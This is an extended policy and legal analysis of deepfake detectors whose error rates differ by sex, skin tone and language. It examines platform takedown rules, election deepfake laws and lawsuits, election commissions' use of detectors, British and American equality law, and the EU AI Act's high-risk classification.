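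Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, US platforms have 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it reports that it was published without her consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers real photographs as well as deepfakes, so the platform doesn't need to determine whether the image is a deepfake. A detector that is less accurate for dark-skinned women therefore need not delay the removal of images they report.

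The Act protects platforms from liability for removals made in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and it doesn't require them to offer the uploader an appeal. Like the Indian rules, it means platforms face few consequences for a wrongful removal. The risk of wrongful removal under the Act comes mainly from false or mistaken complaints, which no test of a detector would reveal.

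### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post, so governments can't use it to make platforms scan every upload with a detector. The Act does require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their own moderation systems. In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno contrasts this approach with Britain's Online Safety Act, which compels platforms to look for fraud proactively.

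Discrimination is among the risks that these very large platforms must assess. A platform that knew its detector flagged genuine videos of dark-skinned people three times as often as others would therefore find it hard to justify leaving this out. But the Act doesn't tell platforms to measure error rates by sex or skin tone, and a platform that hasn't measured a gap has nothing specific to report. (The EU's AI Act raises separate questions about labels and discrimination.)

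The Digital Services Act requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error, and very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. This breakdown could be useful, because Segna and colleagues found that individual detectors can do better in some languages than in others. Platforms that can report accuracy by language can hardly argue that breaking down error rates is impossible in principle. However, language is easier to record than skin tone, and a single accuracy figure for all moderation in Spanish could hide a very poor deepfake detector.

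### Whether appeals and audits can reveal a gap

The Digital Services Act also gives users rights when a platform removes or demotes their posts. The platform must give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Users can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automation alone, and they can then take it to an outside dispute body. But someone whose genuine video is only mislabeled "AI-generated" might have none of these rights, because a label might not count as a restriction.

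Appeals correct individual mistakes but are a poor measure of how mistakes are distributed between groups. In the example of a million uploads, the detector wrongly flags 4,950 videos from group A and 14,850 from group B. Suppose 20% of the affected uploaders in group A appeal but only 5% in group B do, perhaps because they trust the platform less or the form isn't in their language. If every appeal succeeds, the platform will reverse 990 flags for group A and about 743 for group B. Anyone who counted successful appeals would conclude that the detector treated group A worse, even though it wrongly flagged three times as many videos from group B.

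Most platforms couldn't make that comparison, because they don't know which groups the people in their videos belong to. Asking users for their race or sex would only partly help, since the uploader is often not the person in the video. Missed fakes are even harder to count by group, because the person shown may never learn that the video exists.

Human review doesn't solve the problem either. People are poor at spotting deepfakes by eye, and a reviewer who sees the detector's score may defer to it. Reviewers are more useful when they have other evidence, such as the original file or other footage of the same event.

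An audit could find a gap in false positive rates between groups even if the platform has no demographic data about its users. The Digital Services Act already requires annual independent audits of very large platforms, though it doesn't prescribe this kind of test. An auditor could run the platform's detector on genuine videos of volunteers who have reported their own demographics, and count how often it flags each group. With 1,000 people per group, false positive rates of 1% and 3% would produce about 10 and 30 flags. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.5% to 1.8% and 2.0% to 4.3%, don't overlap. If the platform used a stricter threshold, with rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the auditor would need about 10,000 people per group to see the same threefold difference as clearly. A test of that size would be expensive, but a company that scans a million videos a day could afford it.

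Another kind of unequal treatment can be seen in cases before Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who review some of the company's moderation decisions. In July 2024 the Board ruled on two AI-generated nude images of female public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had already added the American woman's image to a database used to find copies, so its software automatically removed a new post of it. A user reported the Indian woman's image on Instagram, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed the report and the image stayed up. Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case.

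The Board criticised Meta for relying on press coverage to decide which images to add to the database, since most victims of sexual deepfakes are not famous. An audit of the detector alone would have missed this problem. But the Board rules on only a small number of selected cases, so it can't establish how often errors affect each group.

### What weaker detection costs women

People targeted by deepfakes have a claim to fair treatment, as do people who are wrongly flagged. If a platform responded to unequal false positives by raising its threshold or switching the detector off, more deepfakes would get through, and women would bear much of the harm. Romero-Moreno, in *Deepfake detection in generative AI*, cites another legal article for the figure that women are 99% of the victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. An exact share is hard to verify when many victims never come forward,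 but there is little doubt that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women.

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 10,000 of them fake, and raises its detector's threshold so that the false positive rate falls from 3% to 1% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. The platform then flags 19,800 fewer genuine videos and misses 2,000 more fakes. This is a good trade if a flag only adds a label and most of the fakes are harmless jokes. If the 2,000 fakes are sexual, it is a terrible one, because the platform can remove a label from a genuine video but can't delete copies of a fake that strangers have saved.

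A stricter threshold, meant to avoid flagging genuine videos, might also hurt women more than men. In Wu and colleagues' small test, FTCN caught fakes of women and men about equally often at the looser threshold, but at the stricter one it caught fakes of women less often.

This argument for aggressive detection is strongest for images that nobody has reported yet. Once a woman complains, the Indian rules and the TAKE IT DOWN Act require removal whether the image is a photograph or a deepfake, so the platform can act fast without lowering its detection threshold for ordinary videos. But CIS India, a research organisation, warned in 2021 that complaints could be misused because India's rule let anyone complain on behalf of the person shown. People offended by sexual images that marginalised communities share consensually could get them removed. CIS India recommended accepting complaints only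 from the person shown or someone legally authorised to act for them.

But a victim can't report an image that she doesn't know about, and a search for identical copies may miss a slightly altered one. A platform could therefore use a lower detection threshold for nude images than for other uploads and hold any that score above it until a person has checked them. This would delay some consensual images, but it could stop a deepfake before it was published. The protection would still be unequal if the detector missed a larger share of fakes of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned women. A rule that required only equal false positive rates would give the platform no reason to fix that.

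## Deepfake disputes during elections

Election campaigns leave little time to check a detector's result. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, wants candidates to learn of serious deepfakes within three hours because a post can go viral in about that time, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). If a platform takes a week to remove a mistaken label, people may already have voted, and elections are rarely rerun.

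Candidates also have a motive to deny genuine recordings. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a video of him making controversial promises was a deepfake. The footage had several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter, and anlen (2025) argues in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* that this combination would have been almost impossible to fake at the time.

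It is unclear how common such denials are. In *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, Roth and Gotsis (2026) searched a public database in April and found 2,201 political deepfakes but only 13 real items that somebody had falsely called fake. The database mainly collects deepfakes, so it probably misses many false denials. The liar's dividend grows with public awareness of deepfakes. Lepper (2026) reports in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* that 30% of respondents to a poll before the UK's May 2026 local elections said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made item about a candidate or politician.

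A candidate can refute some fakes without a detector. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She could refute it by saying that she was still running, and she went on to win. A supposedly leaked recording of a private conversation is much harder to settle, because the candidate would probably deny it whether it was real or fake.

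### A genuine recording flagged two days before the vote

Suppose somebody leaks a phone recording in which a candidate, speaking a minority language, offers a donor a public contract. The recording is genuine, but she calls it a deepfake. Two days before the election, a fact-checker runs it through a detector, which labels it fake, and news sites report the result within the hour.

Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of fakes in every language, but wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings in the majority language and 20% in hers. (LADDER wrongly flagged more than 20% in every language of one collection.) Nobody knows what share of such leaks is fake, so this example assumes one in ten. A flagged recording would then have an 83% chance of being fake if she were speaking the majority language, but only a 33% chance in her own.

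When a detector wrongly labels a genuine, damaging recording as fake, the politician in it keeps votes she would otherwise have lost. This harms her rivals, whoever leaked the recording, and the voters, including those who share her language. If the recording had been a genuine speech she wanted people to hear, she would have lost votes through the same error. A high false positive rate for one group therefore protects dishonest politicians in that group and puts honest ones at a disadvantage.

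Two days is long enough to test the detector on genuine recordings of her, as an examiner might in a court case, and candidates have usually been recorded many times. If the detector flags ten of 50 of these clips, all in the same language as the leak and compressed to sound like it, its false positive rate for her is probably between 10% and 34%. Under the other assumptions above, the chance that the leak is fake is then between 23% and 50%. This is a good reason not to report the flag as proof, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

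The fact-checker could also ask who else was in the room and whether the person who leaked the recording still has the original file. If neither question is answered before polling day, the fact-checker should give the honest verdict of "unverified" and explain why the detector's result deserves little weight. The candidate would still benefit from the doubt, but less than if the verdict were "fake".

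### Reports from outside the West

People who verify recordings professionally have warned that deepfake detectors work poorly for some electorates. In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS said that most tools offered at best 85% to 90% confidence, and that this fell sharply when the people in a recording were not white or did not speak English. He blamed training data dominated by Western faces and US-accented English.

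Others quoted in the article described practical obstacles. Richard Ngamita, whose organisation Thraets studies digital threats in Africa, said that low-quality pictures from cheap phones made detectors less reliable. His team had to send files to a European university. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, said that getting a confident answer from outside experts took at least a few weeks, which is far too long for most campaign disputes.

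These are expert impressions rather than test results. Even if a detector gives lower confidence scores for videos from Senegal, it could still classify them correctly.

WITNESS also runs a rapid response force that connects journalists and human rights groups with forensic experts, and anlen, who works there, describes some of its cases. In Cambodia, some tools did not support Khmer, so they could not analyse leaked audio in which a former prime minister seemed to order an assassination. In Ghana, tests of a suspected deepfake of a politician gave uncertain results, which anlen attributes partly to compression and partly to the person's darker skin. In Sudan, detectors failed on a walkie-talkie recording because their training data contained nothing like it.

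The Cambodian case is good evidence of unequal service, since a tool that can't process Khmer is no use to Khmer speakers. The Ghanaian case is weaker evidence, because one video isn't enough to separate the effect of skin tone from that of compression. The force presumably receives mostly recordings that somebody has found hard to check, so its cases can't show how often detectors fail.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August, ahead of the US midterms of November 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). When the Center reran its tests on six image generators in October, it found real safety improvements at only one company, according to *Major AI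 Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). So election fakes were easy to make, and a voter who asked a chatbot about one could easily get a wrong answer. But these results don't show whether chatbots serve some voters worse than others.

anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, a proposal for evaluating detectors, list fairness among the reasons that detectors often disappoint in real use. The measurements that support this still come from laboratory collections, where some detectors did much better in one language than in another. Nobody appears to have published error rates by group or language for a detector used in an actual campaign.

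### What election laws make someone decide

Election laws on deepfakes assign disputes to different decision-makers, who act at very different speeds. Roth and Gotsis, who work for the parliament of New South Wales, describe most of the laws below, and Digital Today reports the South Korean penalty.

| Law | What someone must decide | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, first offence | Does AI-made electoral material show a real person doing something they did not do? | A criminal court | For an individual, 6 months in prison and A$6,600 |
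| New South Wales, second offence | Does realistic AI-made electoral material lack a label? | A criminal court | For an individual, 6 months in prison and A$2,200 |
| South Korea | Is campaign material an illegal deepfake? | The election commission, police, prosecutors and courts | 7 years in prison or 50 million won |
| Manitoba, Canada | Did somebody knowingly spread a deepfake to affect the result or undermine confidence in it? | The Commissioner of Elections, who can issue a stop notice | C$20,000 for each day of ignoring the notice |
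| Singapore | Does online election advertising contain a banned deepfake? | The Returning Officer, who can order its removal | S$1 million for a platform that refuses |
| 24 US states | Did political media need a disclosure that it contains a deepfake? | Varies by state | Varies by state |

The New South Wales offences date from March 2026 and will first be tested at the state's 2027 election. They apply from the formal start of an election until 6 pm on polling day. The depicted person's written consent is a defence to the first of these offences, but a label is not. A court would have to find the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, probably long after the vote.

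Somebody who shared the genuine recording in the invented case would not commit the first offence, whatever a detector's result, because the candidate did say those words. This would be true even if a journalist had used AI to remove background noise, which might be what triggered the detector. Many people would still be reluctant to share a recording that news sites were calling fake.

Manitoba's and Singapore's laws allow an official to intervene before the vote. This makes them more useful against deepfakes but also more dangerous when a detector wrongly flags a genuine recording, because an official who trusts the detector could suppress the recording until after the election.

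Disclosure laws involve less guesswork for honest advertisers, who know whether they used AI. Somebody must still decide whether an unlabelled advertisement needed a label. If detectors wrongly flag one group's speech more often, honest candidates from that group could face more complaints.

The FAIR Elections Act, a bill that Democratic senators introduced in June 2026, focuses on lies about the voting process. According to Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception*, it would cover AI-generated falsehoods about who can vote, or when, where or how to vote, if the distributor knows they are false and wants to stop someone from voting. It would also cover some fake depictions of election officials. The attorney general could ask a federal court for an urgent order.

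A judge can check a polling date against the official one, so a detector's error would matter less under this bill than under a general ban. The government would still have to show that AI made the material. The bill would not cover most fake recordings of candidates.

### The American lawsuits

California passed two election deepfake laws in September 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material in the 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, the 60 days after it. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates.

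Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day the governor signed California's election deepfake bills. X and the satire site The Babylon Bee later sued too. Federal judge John Mendez temporarily blocked one of the laws, AB 2839, in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page that Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute have since updated, summarises the judge's reasons. He held that California had gone straight to censorship instead of relying on fact-checking and speech that answers the fake. He also held that compulsory labels would ruin satire, and that the law was so vague the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

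Mendez struck down AB 2655 the same month. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he found the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Institute still listed the case as open in August. Unless the appeal succeeds, California can't enforce either law against the people and companies that sued.

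Minnesota's law has survived so far. It makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of a candidate in certain periods before an election, knowingly or with reckless disregard for whether it is one. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it too. In January 2025 a judge refused to block it, finding that it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson, who had voted for it, had waited too long to sue. (The judge also threw out an expert's statement that the state had submitted on the dangers of deepfakes, because a chatbot had invented some of its citations.)

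The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal in February 2026, and the case is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In December 2025, a judge ruled that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. These rulings leave open whether the law is constitutional.

Fact-checking, which Mendez prefers, leaves journalists to decide what is authentic, and they may depend on a detector that no court has examined. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2025 experiment in which fact-checks greatly reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the damage that fake scandal videos did to politicians' reputations. A mistaken fact-check might be just as persuasive, and in the invented case it would clear a candidate of something she had done.

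### Detectors at election commissions

The UK's Electoral Commission tested a detection system around the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales. AI tools scored online posts, and a human analyst reviewed every potential deepfake before the Commission acted. Ball reports that the tools analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. The analysts judged ten of them seriously misleading and referred them to platforms or the police.

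These figures don't show how accurate the tools were. Some of the other 137 posts may have been actual deepfakes that were harmless or obvious jokes. Roth and Gotsis discuss a sample of deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election in which 78% did not rely on deception. The figures also leave out any deepfakes that the tools missed.

The Commission can ask a platform to remove a post but can't order it to. In *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026), Rangarajan describes the scoring and the human review but gives no standard of proof and no measure of success. The level of certainty required can reasonably differ between actions. Privately warning a candidate about a possible deepfake usually does little harm if the warning is wrong, but if the recording is a genuine leak, even a private warning gives her an official reason to deny it.

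South Korea's National Election Commission relies on detectors more heavily. In 2025 it checked videos in three steps, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025). Staff first watched and listened to a video. If they couldn't tell whether it was genuine, they ran a detector called Aegis and checked its result against other models. AI experts then made a judgement. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that before the local elections of June 2026, an official said the commission was "increasingly dependent" on the program because people could no longer tell by eye whether many videos were genuine.

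The number of cases helps explain this. The commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in under three weeks of early 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Ahn (2026) reports in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* that more than 10,000 illegal AI-made items appeared during the 2025 presidential race.

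In March 2026 the South Korean government also introduced a detector that combines the five best models from a competition. Digital Today reports that it is 97% accurate, compared with 92% for a single model. That figure doesn't separate real videos flagged as fake from fakes that were missed. It also might not hold in a campaign, because a detector used only on videos that human viewers couldn't classify would face harder cases than one tested on a general collection.

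Asia Business Daily reports that, according to the justice minister, the election commission, police and prosecutors can step in once a government program verifies a deepfake. Courts would still require proof before convicting anyone. But if officials open investigations based on the program's result, its threshold for labeling something a deepfake in effect becomes the standard of proof for opening an investigation.

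Neither commission appears to have published error rates by sex, age, skin tone or language. Language would be the easiest to test first. For example, the Electoral Commission could run its tools on 500 genuine clips of politicians speaking Welsh and 500 of politicians speaking English. Such speeches are easy to find, and this many clips would be enough to reveal a large gap in false positive rates.

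### Whether an unreliable detector is worse than none

The British government rejected calls to ban AI deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). This is a better argument against punishing people based on a detector's result alone than against a ban, since other evidence can sometimes prove that a video is fake. After a fake video showed the MP George Freeman defecting to another party, he could deny it, but the police told him that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

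Some people who work on detection are also wary of it. In the Sudanese case, analysts thought no answer was better than a bad one. In Mexico, public detection tools gave conflicting and inconclusive results on two versions of a picture of the president with a drug lord. This was worse than no answer, anlen thinks, because it added to the confusion. Diya worries that spending on detection takes money from news outlets and civil society groups that the public could trust.

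An unreliable detector does harm mainly when people believe its verdicts too readily. Take 1,000 disputed recordings in each language of the invented case, with 100 fakes in each set, and suppose that voters have no other evidence:

| | Majority language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings wrongly flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Fakes missed | 10 | 10 |
| Voters' mistakes if they believe every verdict | 28 | 190 |
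| Voters' mistakes if they ignore the detector and believe every recording | 100 | 100 |

Using the same detector is much better than using none for one electorate but much worse for the other. If rejecting a real recording is as harmful as believing a fake one, trusting the detector does more harm than believing every recording when most of the recordings it flags are real. With these error rates, that happens when fewer than 2.2% of disputed recordings in the majority language are fake, or fewer than 18.2% in the minority language.

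An election body could respond by withholding verdicts in languages where the detector performs badly or hasn't been tested. This is probably right when most disputed recordings are genuine. But if half were fake, voters who believed every verdict in the minority language would make 150 mistakes per 1,000 recordings, compared with 500 if they believed every recording. Withholding verdicts would then leave minority-language candidates more exposed to deepfakes than their rivals. The election body can avoid part of this problem by testing its detector in every campaign language before the campaign begins, while there is still time to find a better one.

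## What equality law and the EU AI Act require

The rules on evidence, platforms and elections mostly let judges, companies and officials decide whether to check a detector for unequal error rates between groups. British equality law requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries about bias before they rely on a detector. American federal law has almost no such requirement. The EU's AI Act will probably require vendors of police detectors to look for bias, but not until December 2027.

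A hypothetical police force runs every video the public submits as evidence through a detector. The detector flags 2% of genuine videos of light-skinned people as fake, and 8% of those of dark-skinned people. Officers often drop a complaint when the detector flags the main evidence.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, which an employment tribunal quotes in *Martine Roberts v Woven Solutions Ltd*, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The police force uses the same detector and threshold for everybody, so a complainant would struggle to show direct discrimination.

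Indirect discrimination concerns the effects of a neutral practice. Under section 19 of the Act, the practice must put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the claimant must suffer that disadvantage herself. The force can still defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. American lawyers call the equivalent claim disparate impact.

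The size of the disadvantage depends on how lawyers measure it. As a rule of thumb, American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio of success rates below four-fifths as a warning sign. The detector correctly passes 98% of genuine videos of light-skinned people and 92% of those of dark-skinned people, a ratio of 94%, which is well above that threshold. But genuine videos of dark-skinned people are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged (8% against 2%). Error rates are the better measure here because the harm comes from wrongful flags.

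A light-skinned woman whose video shows mainly her dark-skinned attacker also faces the higher error rate. Since 2024 the Equality Act has allowed a claim by someone outside the disadvantaged group who suffers substantively the same disadvantage. The rule follows *CHEZ* (2015), in which an electricity company had hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. The woman could argue similarly, but would first have to show that the detector disadvantages dark-skinned people as a group. Dark-skinned people probably appear more often in videos that dark-skinned complainants submit, which would help her show this.

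Keeping fabricated evidence out of investigations is a legitimate aim. Whether the practice is proportionate depends on the alternatives. The force could examine the complainant's phone before dropping her case, or buy a detector with a smaller gap between groups. Training methods can now bring that gap below two points on a benchmark, so the force would struggle to argue that a large gap is unavoidable, at least on familiar kinds of recording.

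Setting a higher threshold for dark-skinned people would narrow the gap in false positives, but it looks like direct race discrimination, which British law doesn't allow the force to justify as proportionate. A light-skinned man whose genuine video scored just above his group's threshold could say that the force would have accepted the same score from a dark-skinned man. Retraining the detector so that one threshold works for everyone is much safer.

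### Bridges and the duty to find out

A complainant whose video has been flagged is unlikely to know the detector's error rates for any group. In Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act, the public sector equality duty, puts some of the work of checking these rates on the police. It requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on how this duty applies to software concerns face recognition.

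Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate about 50 times at public events. It compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff, lost his case in the lower court in 2019. In August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds of appeal, including the equality duty, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

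In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the force lost on this ground although nobody had shown that its software was biased. The Court of Appeal said the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. An expert, Dr Jain, testified that programs of this kind sometimes have such bias, but he couldn't assess this one because the manufacturer kept the details confidential. The judges found the secrecy understandable, but held that the force still had to fulfil its duty and could not delegate it.

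The lower court had relied on the absence of evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal said this was "to put the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to stop authorities from overlooking information they should consider. Authorities must take reasonable steps to find out what they may not yet know, though the duty "does not require the impossible".

In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) welcomed the ruling as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. A British government blog post, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), said the ruling probably had significant implications for public-sector algorithms generally.

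The same reasoning applies to deepfake detectors, because the equality duty covers whatever public authorities do. The police force in the example has adopted a seemingly neutral tool that may affect groups differently. Research detectors often have unequal error rates across groups, which is the same kind of general evidence that Dr Jain offered about face recognition. If nobody has published error rates by group for the force's commercial detector, the force is in much the same position as South Wales Police, which lost its case.

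Deepfake detectors differ from the facial recognition system used in Cardiff, and most of the differences strengthen the case for checking them. In Cardiff, an officer reviewed each match before anyone intervened. The lower court found this "human failsafe" reassuring, but the appeal court found it insufficient. Human review is a weaker safeguard for a deepfake detector, because people can compare two photographs of faces with some success but do little better than guessing when asked to spot deepfakes. The case for checking is weaker where a detector is used less often. A force that checks a dozen videos a year can reasonably spend less on testing than one that scans crowds.

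The reasonableness standard is not very demanding technically. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer's witness said that the faces in the training data were roughly half male and half female, with a wide range of ethnicities. Dr Jain replied that a proper assessment would need the composition of the training data. The judges did not decide between them. For a deepfake detector, counting false positives on volunteers' genuine videos would avoid that dispute, and several forces using the same product could share the cost of one test.

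The public sector equality duty governs process rather than outcome, as Goudie (2020) notes from the judgment in the paper *PSED*. A police force could measure the gap in accuracy between groups, consider it properly and still keep the detector. Only a claim of indirect discrimination would then test whether keeping it was justified. Breach of the duty does not entitle anyone to damages, and Bridges won a declaration. But the figures a careful force collects could help a later claimant, if she can obtain them.

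The Law Gazette reported that the judges hoped other police forces planning to use face recognition would also check for bias. The duty applies to anyone exercising public functions, so a body such as the Electoral Commission, which has tested AI tools on election posts, should check its detector for bias too. The duty does not apply to judges exercising judicial functions, so a judge who consulted a detector would have to rely on the law of evidence.

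### What American law leaves

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection would be little help to the dark-skinned complainants in the example. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect alone does not make an official practice unconstitutional, and that the challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose. The detector in the example has the same fourfold disparity, but the force bought it to catch fakes, which is not a discriminatory purpose.

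Knowing about the gap and doing nothing would not necessarily amount to such a purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court required proof that officials chose a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, and not merely in spite of it. Refusing to fix a known gap that is easy to fix might be evidence of purpose, but a force that never measured the gap would face even less legal risk. American constitutional law therefore gives forces a slight incentive not to measure the gap, whereas British law penalises them for failing to do so.

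Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including most police departments. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also banned practices with an unjustified disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government.

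The federal government has since largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. Someone who complained to the department about a detector that is less accurate for some groups would now need evidence of intentional discrimination.

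Some state laws still cover unintentional discrimination. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender, and it lets people sue. A neighbourhood group used the Act to challenge police deployment in Chicago, alleging that it led to slower responses to emergency calls in minority areas. A challenge to a police deepfake detector would fit this law quite well. California also bars discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations cover discriminatory effects.

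Colorado seemed likely to go further with its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators replaced it in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower act that relies more on notices and explanations to the people affected. Both versions focus on consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and insurance. An officer's decision to distrust a video does not obviously fit that category, so even the original act might have done little for the complainants in the example.

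American law also makes group-specific thresholds risky. A police force that applied one threshold to dark-skinned people and another to light-skinned people would be classifying them by race, which courts allow only when the reason is compelling and the means are narrowly tailored to it. Testing a detector on volunteers from different groups does not raise this problem, because the force would still treat every complainant's video the same way.

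### Is a police detector high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), treated every system on its version of the list as high-risk. That list had separate entries for police systems that detect deepfakes and police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) therefore used deepfake detection as one of its two examples of a high-risk forensic tool.

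In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed deleting the deepfake entry from the list of high-risk AI systems. The list in the final law, the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), omits the entry but still includes systems that police use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" while investigating or prosecuting crimes.

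A vendor could argue from this history that police detectors are no longer high-risk. The 2021 proposal would not have needed a separate entry for them if the evidence entry had already covered them, and legislators presumably intended deleting that separate entry to have an effect.

This argument is insufficient because the deleted entry covered any deepfake detection by police, including internet searches for fakes that might never become evidence. Deleting it removed those uses from the list, but a detector that checks whether a complainant's video is genuine still evaluates the reliability of evidence in the ordinary sense of the words. The reasons given in the Act's preamble also apply, including the danger that inaccurate or poorly tested police systems will single people out unfairly and impair the right to a fair trial.

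The Commission now takes this view as well in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page place police tools for checking video, audio and images for manipulation within the evidence entry, and explicitly mention deepfakes. The general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

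The user and purpose matter more than the software, so the same detector can be high-risk in one office and not in another:

| Use of the detector | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Police check a video offered as evidence | Yes, under the draft guidelines |
| Police sort child abuse images into new, known and deepfake material | Not under the evidence entry, according to the draft guidelines |
| Asylum officials check an applicant's video | Probably, because the list covers assessing the reliability of evidence in asylum cases |
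| A judge runs or commissions a detector | Arguably, because the list covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts |
| A private party's expert uses one in a lawsuit | Probably not |
| An election commission scans posts | Probably not, unless it is investigating a crime |
| A platform scans uploads | No |

The second row is troubling. The Commission reasons that sorting abuse images only helps police to prioritise them. But if police look at suspected deepfakes last, a false positive could delay the search for a real child, and if the detector errs more often with dark-skinned children, they will wait longer. The draft leaves open that such a tool could be high-risk under another entry, such as the one on assessing who may become a victim of crime, but it would be better to say so explicitly.

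Systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence a decision. Software that files videos by date would qualify, but a detector whose score affects whether an officer believes a video should not, even if the officer makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement does not by itself take a system off the list.

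A vendor could try to avoid the duties by selling its detector for general use and telling customers not to use it for police work. A police force that used it anyway could become the legal "provider" and take on those duties. A 2026 amendment requires the original vendor to help such a new provider with documents and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out changing the product into a high-risk system. In that case, the force could be responsible for a detector it cannot examine in detail, though it could measure the error rates by running the detector on volunteers' videos.

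### What the vendor would have to check

Once the high-risk duties apply, a vendor of police detectors must examine its training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. For a detector, this should mean the people shown in the recordings, regardless of who submitted them.

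The vendor must also make the system appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions for users. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the system's performance for specific groups, and the technical documentation must cover its accuracy for those groups. These requirements come very close to requiring error rates by group. A careful vendor would report both the false positive rate and the detection rate instead of a single accuracy figure.

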